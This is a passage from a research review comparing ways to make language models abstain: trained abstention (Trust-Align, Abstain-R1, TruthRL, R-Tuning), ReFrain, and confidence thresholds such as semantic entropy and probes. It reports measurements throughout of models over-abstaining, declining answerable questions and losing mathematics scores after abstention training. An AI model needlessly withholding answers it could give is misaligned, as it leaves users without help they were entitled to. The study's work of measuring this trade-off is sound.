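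"Answer Accuracy" is the benchmark's average score on answerable questions. Three judge models give one point for a correct answer, half a point for a partly correct one and nothing for an error or an abstention. The researchers used this measure to compare three models fine-tuned to abstain with the Qwen2.5 models they came from. Two are Trust-Align models of different sizes, trained to answer only from retrieved documents. The third, Abstain-R1, was trained to say what information is missing when it declines. In the table, the base models' attempt rates and Abstain-R1's accuracy per attempted answer were calculated by dividing the published figures.

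| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answer Accuracy | Accuracy per attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | about 98% | 35.7% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 89.3% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 73.1% | 87.7% | 44.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 96% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 42.7% | 89.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

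Answer Accuracy fell by more than half in both Trust-Align models, but their accuracy per attempted answer hardly changed. *DeclineCraft* concludes that they answer about as accurately as their base models. This slightly overstates how well they answer, because the base models attempted nearly every question, including harder ones that the Trust-Align models skipped.

Judging from the published figures, answers to the questions that the Trust-Align models still attempted probably got a little worse. Qwen2.5 3B earned about 344 points on the 700 answerable questions. It averaged 43.2%, or about 171 points, on the 395 that Trust-Align 3B declined, which leaves 173 points, or 56.7%, for the 305 that Trust-Align 3B attempted. Trust-Align 3B scored 52.2% on those 305. The same calculation for the larger pair gives 65.3% against 57.4%. With about 300 questions in each comparison, the smaller gap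 could be chance.

Most of the loss in Answer Accuracy still came from abstentions. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 26.4 points, about 24.4 from abstentions and 2.0 from worse answers. The 7-billion-parameter model lost about 30.0 points from abstentions and 3.4 from worse answers. By abstaining, each Trust-Align model lost about half of the points its base model had earned. The questions that Trust-Align 3B declined weren't especially hard. The benchmark's other test runs, which cover 27 models, averaged 65.7% on those questions and 68.5% on all the answerable ones.

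The researchers warn that they tested these models outside the conditions they were trained for. Trust-Align learned to decline whenever the documents don't state the answer, while the benchmark also accepts answers from memory. But that rule can't explain much of the loss. The search returned the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model that applied the rule perfectly would have declined about 9% of them, while Trust-Align 3B declined 56%.

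Abstain-R1 achieved a better tradeoff. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted is eleven points above its base model's, but this doesn't show that it learned to answer better, because skipping questions the base model gets wrong could alone have raised accuracy to as much as 67%. With Abstain-R1's own prompt template, the base model already declined 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. The training itself therefore added twelve points of correct abstention and reduced attempts by about three points.

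*DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning didn't improve the trade-off by comparing these models with others, the best of which are much larger. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 3B correctly declined 35.7% of the unanswerable questions, while the best of the other models declined 73.7% at about the same attempt rate. A fairer test for a small model is whether it beats random abstention. If the Qwen2.5 models had withheld replies at random until they attempted as few questions as Trust-Align, they would have declined about 71% and 81% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align declined 89.3% and 89.7%, so the training did teach the models to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones to some extent, but they also answered far fewer questions.

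### Whether abstention labels are to blame for changed answers

Any further training can disturb what a model knows. To control for this when they trained their Llama 2 model to abstain, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on the same 8,000 trivia questions, but gave it correct answers instead of "I don't know" labels for the questions it had failed. They then tested both kinds of model on the 1,000 self-generated questions that the original model always got right.

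The model trained on correct answers never declined and got 12.3% of these questions wrong. The model trained with plain abstention labels declined 8.0%, but only 4.1% of its replies lacked the right answer. Without any fine-tuning, 3.2% of the model's replies lacked the right answer when the prompt permitted abstention. Abstention training thus seems to have done very little damage to what the model reliably knew, and much less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

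Yang and colleagues suggest that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. About a quarter of the control's training questions had answers the model was very unlikely to know. Labeling such questions "I don't know" avoids this problem.

Some of the apparent over-abstentions in this test still gave the correct answer. The ten-sample version appeared to decline 9.4% of the questions, but only 3.8% of its replies lacked the correct answer, so at least 5.6% contained both an abstention phrase and the correct answer.

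### How ReFrain protects earlier answers

Newly learned answers may be more fragile. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about pictures, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads both images and text. Every question includes a "none of the above" option. The model should choose it in the unanswerable versions, where the right option is missing or where the options or the picture don't fit the question. More knowledge would not make these versions answerable, so the results may not carry over directly to abstention for lack of knowledge.

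Zhang first fine-tuned the model on answerable questions. Across the 5,626 answerable test questions, this corrected 57 wrong answers and made 29 correct answers wrong. Zhang then added abstention to this adapted model in several ways and tracked each answer separately. One method, CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, trains the model further with an added signal of how well the picture and text match.

| | Answerable questions right | Right answers lost | Errors corrected | New right answers kept, of 57 | Unanswerable questions correctly declined |
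|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model | 87.22% | – | – | 57 | 54.63% |
| Plain abstention fine-tuning | 85.32% | 140 | 33 | 23 | 87.47% |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 86.85% | 62 | 41 | 40 | 64.65% |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 87.22% | 0 | 0 | 57 | 61.94% |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed | 87.08% | 8 | 0 | 55 | 74.05% |

Plain abstention fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by 1.90 points (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.84). This net loss reflects 140 right answers lost and 33 errors corrected. The model lost 34 of the 57 newly learned answers, or 60%, but only about 2% of its other right answers. The newly learned answers were probably close to the line between right and wrong, so almost any further training could make them wrong again. The 60% is a rough figure because the 57 answers come from only 28 groups of related pictures. Zhang's count of lost answers combines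 unnecessary "none of the above" responses with switches to other wrong options.

ReFrain leaves the adapted model unchanged, which makes it a form of selective answering. It works in three steps:

1. A simple classifier reads the scores that the model gives to every possible first word of its reply, and from them estimates whether the question is answerable.
2. On separate pictures, ReFrain finds the highest threshold that loses no more than a chosen share of the model's right answers.
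3. If a new question scores below the threshold, ReFrain replaces the model's reply with "none of the above". Otherwise the reply stands.

ReFrain can turn a right answer into an abstention but never into a wrong answer, and it can't correct the model's errors. How well it protects right answers depends on the classifier's threshold. With the default threshold, it declined 92.16% of the unanswerable questions but lost 298 right answers, more than twice as many as plain fine-tuning.

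ReFrain produced fewer correct abstentions than plain fine-tuning. The drop was 13.4 points when ReFrain was allowed to lose 0.5% of right answers and 25.5 points when it was allowed to lose none. If a wrong reply to an unanswerable question does as much harm as a lost right answer, the 0.5% version beats plain fine-tuning only when fewer than about 12% of users' questions are unanswerable, and nearly half the questions in Zhang's test set were.

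Zhang used 183 groups of pictures to set the "no losses allowed" threshold, which doesn't guarantee that there will be no losses on new pictures. For a new group from the same source, the chance of losing any right answer is at most 1 in 184. On the main test set, the strict version lost two right answers with one model and four with another, neither of which had gone through the adaptation step.

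The 1.90-point loss from plain fine-tuning did not recur in a second test, on 912 answerable questions about a separate collection of diagrams. There, plain fine-tuning lost four right answers and corrected five wrong ones. The looser version of ReFrain lost no right answers, but its rate of declining unanswerable questions was 4.9 points lower, so plain fine-tuning was the better choice on that test.

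### Everyday requests, exams and mathematics

Yang and colleagues also checked whether abstention training made their model less helpful with requests that don't depend on factual recall, such as summaries, creative writing and general communication. Two language models, Auto-J and GPT-4, rated the replies from 1 to 10.

| Version of Llama 2 13B | Auto-J rating | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.56 | 8.62 |
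| Trained to state confidence in words | 5.54 | 8.61 |
| Trained on ten sampled answers | 5.52 | 8.56 |

The differences are tiny. If GPT-4 gave a needless "I don't know" the lowest rating, a fall of 0.06 would mean that the model declined fewer than 1% of the requests. The test gives good evidence that abstaining didn't spread to ordinary writing tasks, but much weaker evidence about exact reasoning, since a judge may give a fluent but slightly faulty reply a high rating.

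The results for mathematics are less reassuring. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* trained three small models with CRaFT, the abstention method that filters its training questions, and with FalseReject, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but not harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA.

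| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9 / 65.5 / 63.1 | 69.0 / 62.6 / 45.3 | 71.2 / 47.6 / 68.2 |
| Abstention only | 65.5 / 42.3 / 51.6 | 70.8 / 37.5 / 43.8 | 65.2 / 45.2 / 53.3 |
| Safety only | 57.4 / 50.3 / 48.5 | 67.5 / 71.1 / 39.5 | 56.7 / 50.9 / 45.5 |
| Abstention, then safety | 61.8 / 66.6 / 57.5 | 70.5 / 70.1 / 44.8 | 69.6 / 51.8 / 67.5 |
| Safety, then abstention | 46.6 / 35.3 / 42.2 | 61.5 / 60.2 / 41.1 | 60.3 / 45.3 / 43.6 |

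Abstention training alone lowered accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark by 23 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen, but by only 2 for Gemma. The study reports only accuracy, which counts a declined problem as wrong, so the models may have declined problems they could solve, as the R-Tuning model in the TruthRL experiments often did. Subsequent safety training raised all three scores above their original levels. Training on harmful requests is unlikely to restore lost mathematical ability, so abstention training had probably suppressed that ability without erasing it.

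The study suggests that training for safety first makes a model less willing to answer in general, before abstention training can make it more selective. The mathematics scores support a simpler explanation, that the last round of training matters most. Abstention training lowered all three models' GSM8K scores whether it came first or second, and safety training after it raised them every time. The safety data, FalseReject, is designed partly to prevent needless refusals, so it may have undone some of the excess caution. The researchers didn't test whether a final round of training on ordinary instructions would do the same. Training on both datasets in a single run gave every model lower scores on all three tests than abstention training followed by safety training.

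Qwen happened to decline the same share of TriviaQA questions, 43.6%, after either order of training. With abstention training first, it answered 44.8% of all questions correctly and 11.6% wrongly. With safety training first, it answered 41.1% correctly and 15.3% wrongly. Since the abstention rate was the same, training on safety first must have led to worse answers or a worse choice of which questions to answer.

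### Reasoning can undo abstention

Fine-tuning a model for reasoning can instead make it abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) found this effect by testing models, without retrieved documents, on questions that called for abstention, including some whose answers had changed since the models' training data ended.

*DeclineCraft* found a similar effect without any retraining. It tested 13 models with and without thinking, the written reasoning a model can produce before it answers. Without wiki passages, thinking lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 points on average. The fall was statistically significant for eight models, and no model showed a significant rise. This set includes Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash and an open model with 235 billion parameters, so the effect isn't confined to small models.

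The cost of the lost abstentions varied a great deal. The table shows three models without wiki passages, before and after switching thinking on.

| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions attempted | Answer Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% → 6.7% | 69.9% → 95.9% | 23.8% → 38.5% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 49.0% → 11.4% | 76.6% → 88.5% | 16.3% → 18.4% |
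| Qwen3 14B | 40.3% → 15.6% | 83.9% → 86.5% | 17.6% → 16.5% |

Thinking recovered many of Gemini's lost answers. The share of answerable questions it attempted rose by 26 points, and its Answer Accuracy rose by almost 15 points. Its accuracy per attempted answer also rose, from about 34% to 40%, so the gain didn't come only from answering more often. Qwen3 14B's correct abstention fell by 25 points, with no gain in Answer Accuracy. Across all 13 models, Answer Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

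Of the abstentions lost to thinking, 54.6% became premise denials, in which the model claims that the unfamiliar item doesn't exist, and the rest became attempted answers. The researchers report that their finding about thinking changes if premise denials also count as abstentions. Their prompt didn't mention that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge, so it was somewhat reasonable for a model to reject a new kind of horse armor after considering every kind it knew. Still, a user who has copper horse armor in the game would find that reply less useful than "I don't know".

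With wiki passages, thinking made almost no difference on average because its effects on different models cancelled out. The rate of correctly declining unanswerable questions rose by 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 points for the other seven.

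## A threshold fixed by training or one set when the model is used

Abstention training fixes how confident a model must be before it answers, so an operator who finds that the model declines too many questions usually has to retrain or replace it. With selective answering, the operator sets the confidence threshold and can change it at any time. The same model can then answer a quiz writer's questions at a threshold of 30% and a pharmacist's at 95%.

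Being able to set the threshold when the model is used helps little if the scores are poor. If training makes a model much better at picking which questions to decline, a fixed threshold could be acceptable. Two studies from October 2026 provide most of the evidence on this.

### Four ways to score an answer

The estimator that needs the least computation is the probability the model gave to its own answer. As a model writes "Wout Weghorst", it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given everything before it. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities over the answer, so it takes almost no computation beyond generating the answer. But the score partly measures how predictable the wording was. If a model reasons in writing first and concludes that the answer is Weghorst, the final answer only repeats the name and may get a probability near 1 whether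 or not it is right.

P(True) shows the model its own answer in a new prompt and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The model reads one more short prompt but doesn't write another answer.

Semantic entropy measures whether the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*, the entropy is

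−Σ *p*_c ln *p*_c.

The entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and about 2.3 when all ten differ. If six answers name Weghorst and the other four each name a different player, it is about 1.2. Low entropy counts as high confidence. The method needs ten extra generations and a comparison of their meanings, which takes a lot of compute for a model that reasons at length before each answer. It also misses consistent mistakes, because a model that is highly confident in a false answer will repeat it ten times.

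A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state at the end of each reply, using graded answers to the training questions. The probe adds very little computation per question, but the developer needs thousands of graded answers and access to the model's internals, and has to refit the probe whenever the model changes.

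| Estimator | Extra work per question | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | None |
| P(True) | One short prompt | None |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers, then comparing them | None |
| Probe | One small calculation | Graded answers and access to hidden states |

All four scores also need a threshold, and choosing one for a target error rate takes some graded answers.

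A developer can also train the model to state its confidence in words. This needs only one generation, but *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that the stated confidence can vary between replies that mean the same thing. In the paper's tests, stated confidence ranked questions less reliably than agreement between samples did.

### Which right answers each method loses

Zhang and colleagues compared training with thresholds on three models: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which is a reasoning model. They used three sets of short factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA) and gave the models no documents to consult. They trained each model separately on each question set, using 5,000 or 10,000 questions, for a total of nine settings.

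They first compared TruthRL, at its usual abstention reward of 0, with selective answering on the original model at matched coverage. They measured how well each method distinguished right answers from wrong ones by the share of its abstentions that replaced a wrong answer. The other abstentions replaced a right one. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Abstentions that cost a right answer, average of nine settings | Original right answers withheld, Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA |
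|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 40.5% | 25.5% |
| P(True) | 25.2% | 11.1% |
| Semantic entropy | 15.4% | 6.0% |
| TruthRL | 15.7% | 6.2% |

If the researchers had withheld answers at random, about 45% of the withheld answers would have been correct. Token probability was therefore barely better than chance, perhaps because these models reasoned before answering. Semantic entropy worked as well as TruthRL for deciding which questions to decline, although the model it was used with had not been trained to abstain.

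TruthRL still had the lower risk, averaging 26.9% compared with 31.3% for semantic entropy. Under the risk formula, this difference comes from answering ability. In every setting, TruthRL corrected more answers than it made wrong, with an average net gain of 5.1% of the answers given. Compared with a good threshold, the training improved the answers rather than the choice of which questions to decline.

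### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train only for accuracy and use a threshold to determine when the model abstains. Zhang and colleagues call this approach Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). Reinforcement learning with a binary reward first teaches the model to answer every question as well as it can. A confidence estimator then scores each answer, and the user sees only those that meet the threshold.

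The researchers compared TAPS with three kinds of abstention training, using the same starting models and training questions. They used the main version of R-Tuning and counted "unsure" as an abstention. Each row of the table shows risk at the trained method's coverage, averaged over the nine settings.

| Trained method | Its risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
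|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

In this comparison, R-Tuning and UCPO made more errors at the same answer rate than the original model with a threshold on a confidence score. TAPS with a probe reduced risk further, to 8.1 points below R-Tuning and 9.4 points below UCPO.

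The result against TruthRL is much closer. Averaged over the three abstention rewards, TAPS with a probe had 1.5 points less risk than TruthRL, and TAPS with semantic entropy had 0.2 points less. With the probe, TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. But the lead comes from Qwen3, where TAPS with the probe did better in all nine comparisons and averaged 5.1 points less risk. Averaged over the other two models, TruthRL had 0.3 points less risk than TAPS with the probe and 0.9 points less than TAPS with semantic entropy.

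Those two figures combine models with somewhat different results. The published risks for each setting allow a separate calculation:

| Model | TAPS risk minus TruthRL risk, probe | TAPS risk minus TruthRL risk, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −5.1 points | −2.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.7 points | +0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.1 points | +1.2 points |

Even the tie with the probe on Llama depends on a single comparison, on PopQA, which TAPS won by 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TAPS is especially promising for reasoning models, but they tested only one. TAPS probably matches TruthRL on ordinary models of this size and may beat it on reasoning models. An operator who wants an adjustable threshold could reasonably choose TAPS even if it only matches TruthRL.

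Accuracy training was responsible for much of this. It lowered the risk of selective answering in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average, and did so in every comparison where the estimator was a probe. It also made the models' own confidence signals less reliable in many cases, particularly for Llama. A probe can adapt because the developer refits it to the trained model, whereas semantic entropy involves no refitting.

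The damage is greatest when an operator wants only a few very safe answers. On Natural Questions, at UCPO's coverage of 14.7%, semantic entropy gave a risk of 19.8% with the original Qwen2.5 and 36.9% after accuracy training. A probable reason is that the trained model gives the same answer in all ten samples to many questions, including some it gets wrong. These questions all tie for the top score, and the researchers break ties at random. Consistent with this explanation, as coverage fell from 47% to 15%, the risk with semantic entropy fell only from 42% to 37%, whereas the risk with a probe fell from 37% to 24%.

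### An abstention reward that barely changes coverage

A developer could try to control a trained model's caution by training several versions with different rewards for abstaining, as Zhang and colleagues did with TruthRL. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 imply confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, so coverage should fall as the reward rises. The cells show coverage at the three rewards in that order.

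| Model | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.7 / 50.6 / 47.0% | 19.5 / 19.7 / 23.2% | 73.9 / 72.7 / 72.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 / 50.5 / 46.4% | 20.3 / 20.1 / 19.0% | 79.1 / 78.1 / 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 / 77.5 / 75.5% | 38.2 / 43.4 / 45.5% | 91.7 / 90.1 / 92.4% |

In eight of the nine settings, coverage varied by less than five points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it varied by seven points in the wrong direction. The models didn't keep to the thresholds either. At a reward of 0.5, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, so its risk should be below 25%. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the risk was between 29% and 39%.

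The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 with more extreme rewards for abstaining. At −1, where an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer, the model answered almost everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, although that reward implies a threshold of only 5%. Raising the reward further made little difference.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which probably explains both the sudden drop and the flat stretch that follows, though Zhang and colleagues don't test this. Suppose a group has four wrong answers, each earning −1, and one abstention. The division cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards, so the abstention has an advantage of +2 whether it earns −0.9, 0 or 0.5. If the abstention also earns −1, there is no gap and therefore no push towards abstaining. The exact reward for abstaining matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong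 answers and abstentions.

Other training runs have produced wider ranges. In TruthRL's original tests with retrieved documents, the abstention rate more than doubled across the same three rewards. Mohamadi and colleagues, who left out the division, got a still wider range on competition mathematics by changing the penalty for errors. But each of these operating points required a separate training run, while changing a threshold on a confidence score requires no training.

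### Adjusting a model that already abstains

An operator can add a confidence threshold to a model that has learned to abstain, but the threshold can only withhold more answers. It can't recover answers to questions the model has already declined. Zhang and colleagues tried this by fitting a probe to the answers that TruthRL gave on Qwen3. On TriviaQA the combination performed about as well as TAPS. On the other two question sets it was sometimes better at low coverage, but TAPS was better near the top of the range they shared. On PopQA that range ended at 20% coverage, so the probe could not recover answers to the other 80% of the questions.

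Asking again can recover some of the declined answers. Mohamadi and colleagues repeated logic puzzles to a model trained with a penalty of L = 1 until it gave an answer, up to 64 times. The share of puzzles it got right rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while the share it declined fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Wrong answers rose from about 3% to about 7%. At L = 1, the additional right answers outweigh the additional wrong ones, and the operator can roughly control coverage by limiting the number of attempts. Repeated asking relies on the model sometimes answering a question it has declined before, so it would do little for a model that always declines.

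### What training abstention into the model still offers

A model that abstains by itself needs no second component and produces either an answer or an abstention in a single pass. This saves ten generations per question compared with semantic entropy. It saves almost no computation compared with a probe, but the operator doesn't need graded answers or access to hidden states. Customers of commercial models usually can't see hidden states, so they can't use a probe unless the provider builds it.

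Trained abstention also did better at high error penalties in Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison, but the alternative was a threshold on the model's stated confidence, which gave only crude control. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, while raising it to 91% cut the share of problems answered correctly from 81% to 43%. The stated confidence values apparently clustered around a few numbers, so the operator had only a few distinct settings to choose from. A probe gives a continuous score and might avoid this problem, but no one has compared one with trained abstention at high penalties.

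The strongest results for thresholds come from questions whose answer is a single name, date or place, and a single score suits such answers. If two of the twenty claims in a long reply are doubtful, withholding the whole reply would also lose the eighteen good ones. Zhang and colleagues leave AI agent tasks and question answering from retrieved documents to later work.

### Training the scorer instead of the model

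Better confidence scores can let a model give answers it would withhold if the scores were poor. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3 14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained a selector to judge the model's answers without changing them. The model first wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights that let the same model predict, from the question and answer alone, whether each answer was right.

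They compared the selector with P(True) from the original model. Its raw P(True) scores were far too high, so they converted them into more realistic probabilities, a step called calibration. If *z* is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "True" and "False", the calibrated probability is

1/(1 + e^(−(*αz* + *β*))),

where *α* and *β* are the values that best fit 500 graded answers to other TriviaQA questions. They calibrated the selector in the same way. Both systems then answered only when the estimated probability of being right was above a threshold of 65% or 85%, which are the break-even thresholds for L of about 1.9 and 5.7.

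Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector raised coverage on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of wrong answers among those given from 23.0% to 14.5%. Moving a threshold along one risk-coverage curve normally can't improve both. However, the averages combine two different results. The selector's coverage at the 65% threshold on TriviaQA is calculated from the other figures.

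| Test and threshold | P(True): coverage / risk | Selector: coverage / risk |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 65% | 40.2% / 23.0% | about 41% / 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 85% | 0.1% / 0% | 20.9% / 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, 65% | 21.2% / 63.2% | 14.7% / 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, 85% | 0.2% / 100% | 4.3% / 33.8% |

At the 65% threshold on TriviaQA, the two systems answered about equally often, and the selector was more accurate. At 85%, P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released more than 400. Calibration had made P(True) scores match how often answers were right, but it couldn't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a smaller set of 200 questions, answers that P(True) scored above 75% were right 83% of the time. If its highest-scoring answers are right only about that often, a calibrated score will almost never exceed 85%, and a system with that threshold will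 withhold nearly every right answer.

Terven and colleagues checked whether the selector had simply benefited from more labels. They refit the P(True) curve on the same 8,000 graded answers, and its results hardly changed. The selector had learned to rank the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for P(True).

The researchers also trained Qwen3 14B itself to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning with three runs of each. Three versions used the same reward and differed in how many replies they compared at once or in how they varied the confidence threshold in the prompt. The fourth kept the penalty for errors fixed whatever threshold the prompt gave. The best version averaged 27.6% coverage and 22.1% risk on TriviaQA, which was lower coverage and higher risk than the selector. It was trained on 504 questions and the selector on 2,000, and results varied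 a lot between runs, so this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Each selector also took less time to train, about 40 minutes on one machine compared with about two hours for each reinforcement-learning run.

On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, the selector did not beat a program that always says "I don't know", which scores zero. A right answer adds one minus the threshold to the score, and a wrong answer subtracts the threshold. At these penalties, the selector averaged −1.2 points per hundred questions and P(True) averaged −3.1. The evidence that the selector does worse than always abstaining is weak, though. The automatic grader required an exact match, and a partial human review found that it had marked some right answers wrong. After those corrections, the selector scored −0.4, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 0.6.

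### When the questions change

A selector with well-calibrated scores shouldn't lose points on average, because it releases an answer only when answering is worth more than abstaining. Terven and colleagues calibrated the selector and P(True) on TriviaQA, then applied both to NQ-Open unchanged. The selector's scores were no longer well calibrated on NQ-Open, where only 66% of the answers it scored above 85% counted as right. Its AUROC there was still 0.79, slightly higher than that of P(True) on TriviaQA, where P(True) had a positive score.

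A change in difficulty alone can cause this. Suppose 60% of a model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones score above the threshold, on any set of questions. Among the answers released,

odds of being right = (right answers / wrong answers before selection) × 6.

On a set where the model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the odds that an answer it gives is right are 1.5 × 6 = 9 to 1, so the risk of a wrong answer is 10%. On a harder set where it gets 25 right, the odds are 2 to 1 and the risk is 33%. The estimator separates right from wrong just as well on both sets, but the same threshold gives more than three times the risk on the harder one. On an easier set where the model gets 90 right, the risk is under 2%, and the system withholds 36 right answers along with 9 wrong ones. If the operator was willing to accept a 10% risk, many of those 36 were withheld needlessly.

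The first kind of failure appears in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), which tested a model that doesn't generate text. When the model was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 3.9% of the time on questions about hazardous biology and 7.5% of the time on cybersecurity. On questions about scientific papers it was wrong 38.1% of the time, but only 21 answers passed the threshold, so the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 59%. Dropping the least confident 40% of answers still raised accuracy from 85.2% to 97.1% in biology and from 63.4% to 78.9% in cybersecurity. An operator could therefore rely on the order of the scores within each of these two subjects, but not on 90% meaning the same thing in both.

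Moving a threshold from one dataset to another can also make a system too cautious. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose the loosest threshold at which they could be 95% confident that risk was no more than 10%. Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.5% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, when they set the threshold on ARC, but only 28.8% when they set it on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam. Two other models answered no ARC questions with the transferred threshold. The models themselves had not changed, and every correct answer they withheld was an over-abstention.

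Changing the prompt can have a similar effect even when the questions stay the same. With its usual prompt, Qwen3 4B answered 86.9% of ARC questions at a risk of 7.3%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the threshold was left unchanged, the model answered only 67.4%, and the risk rose to 20.3%. Salem and colleagues say that reasoning spreads the model's probability more widely. That would explain the lower coverage but not the higher risk, so either the score must also have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, or the answers themselves must have got worse. A new threshold lowered the risk to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36.0% of the questions. Wording the prompt more formally made almost no difference.

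A threshold can also fail when the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues set one threshold on equal shares of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The risk for Qwen3 4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, up from 11% on the original mix. Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty fixed this. But the version of their method that aims to keep every group within the limit reduced coverage on the original mix from 84.9% to 47.8%, and its risk was 1.8%, far below the limit. For every 100 questions, it lost about 32 right answers and avoided about five wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as a right answer does good.

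Thresholds sometimes carry over reasonably well to new texts. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual texts and used them on another. The risk stayed close to the targets, especially the stricter ones, although the trade-off was worse than on the original texts. Operators can't know whether a threshold will carry over without testing it.

Training abstention into the model doesn't avoid the problem, because the model also learns how cautious to be from a particular set of questions. All four versions that Terven and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning scored below zero on NQ-Open, where 49% to 59% of their answers counted as wrong. R-Tuning instead erred toward caution on unfamiliar domains, where the share of right answers it withheld was about three times as high as on familiar ones.

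An external threshold is easier to repair, because the operator can reset it after grading the model's answers to questions from the new source. Even with no errors, an operator needs at least 29 released answers to be 95% confident that risk is at most 10%, because 0.9 to the power of *n*, the number of released answers, has to fall below 0.05. With 25 graded ARC questions, Salem and colleagues could therefore release nothing. With 50, Llama's coverage was 27.7%, about the same as with the threshold from MMLU-Pro. It reached 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500. Adding the old MMLU-Pro questions to those 500 reduced coverage to 41.7%, so it can be better to discard the old questions once an operator has a few hundred graded answers from the new source.

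## Telling the model in the prompt how sure it must be

A confidence threshold applied outside the model requires a score for every answer, plus some graded answers to set the threshold. Stating the threshold in the prompt would require neither. Users could give the same model different thresholds, and a user who got too many "I don't know" replies could lower the threshold and ask again.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark prompts state a confidence threshold *t* and the scoring that goes with it. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to error penalties of L = 1, 3 and 9. At *t* = 0, the model should always answer, because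 a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention.

Their case study tested four frontier models on SimpleQA with the threshold stated in the prompt. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% (L = 3) and 90% (L = 9) they all scored below zero, which is the score for always abstaining. The table gives their scores at these two thresholds in points per hundred questions, as Moon (2026) quotes them in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

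| Model | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | −31 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | −17 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −20 | −101 |

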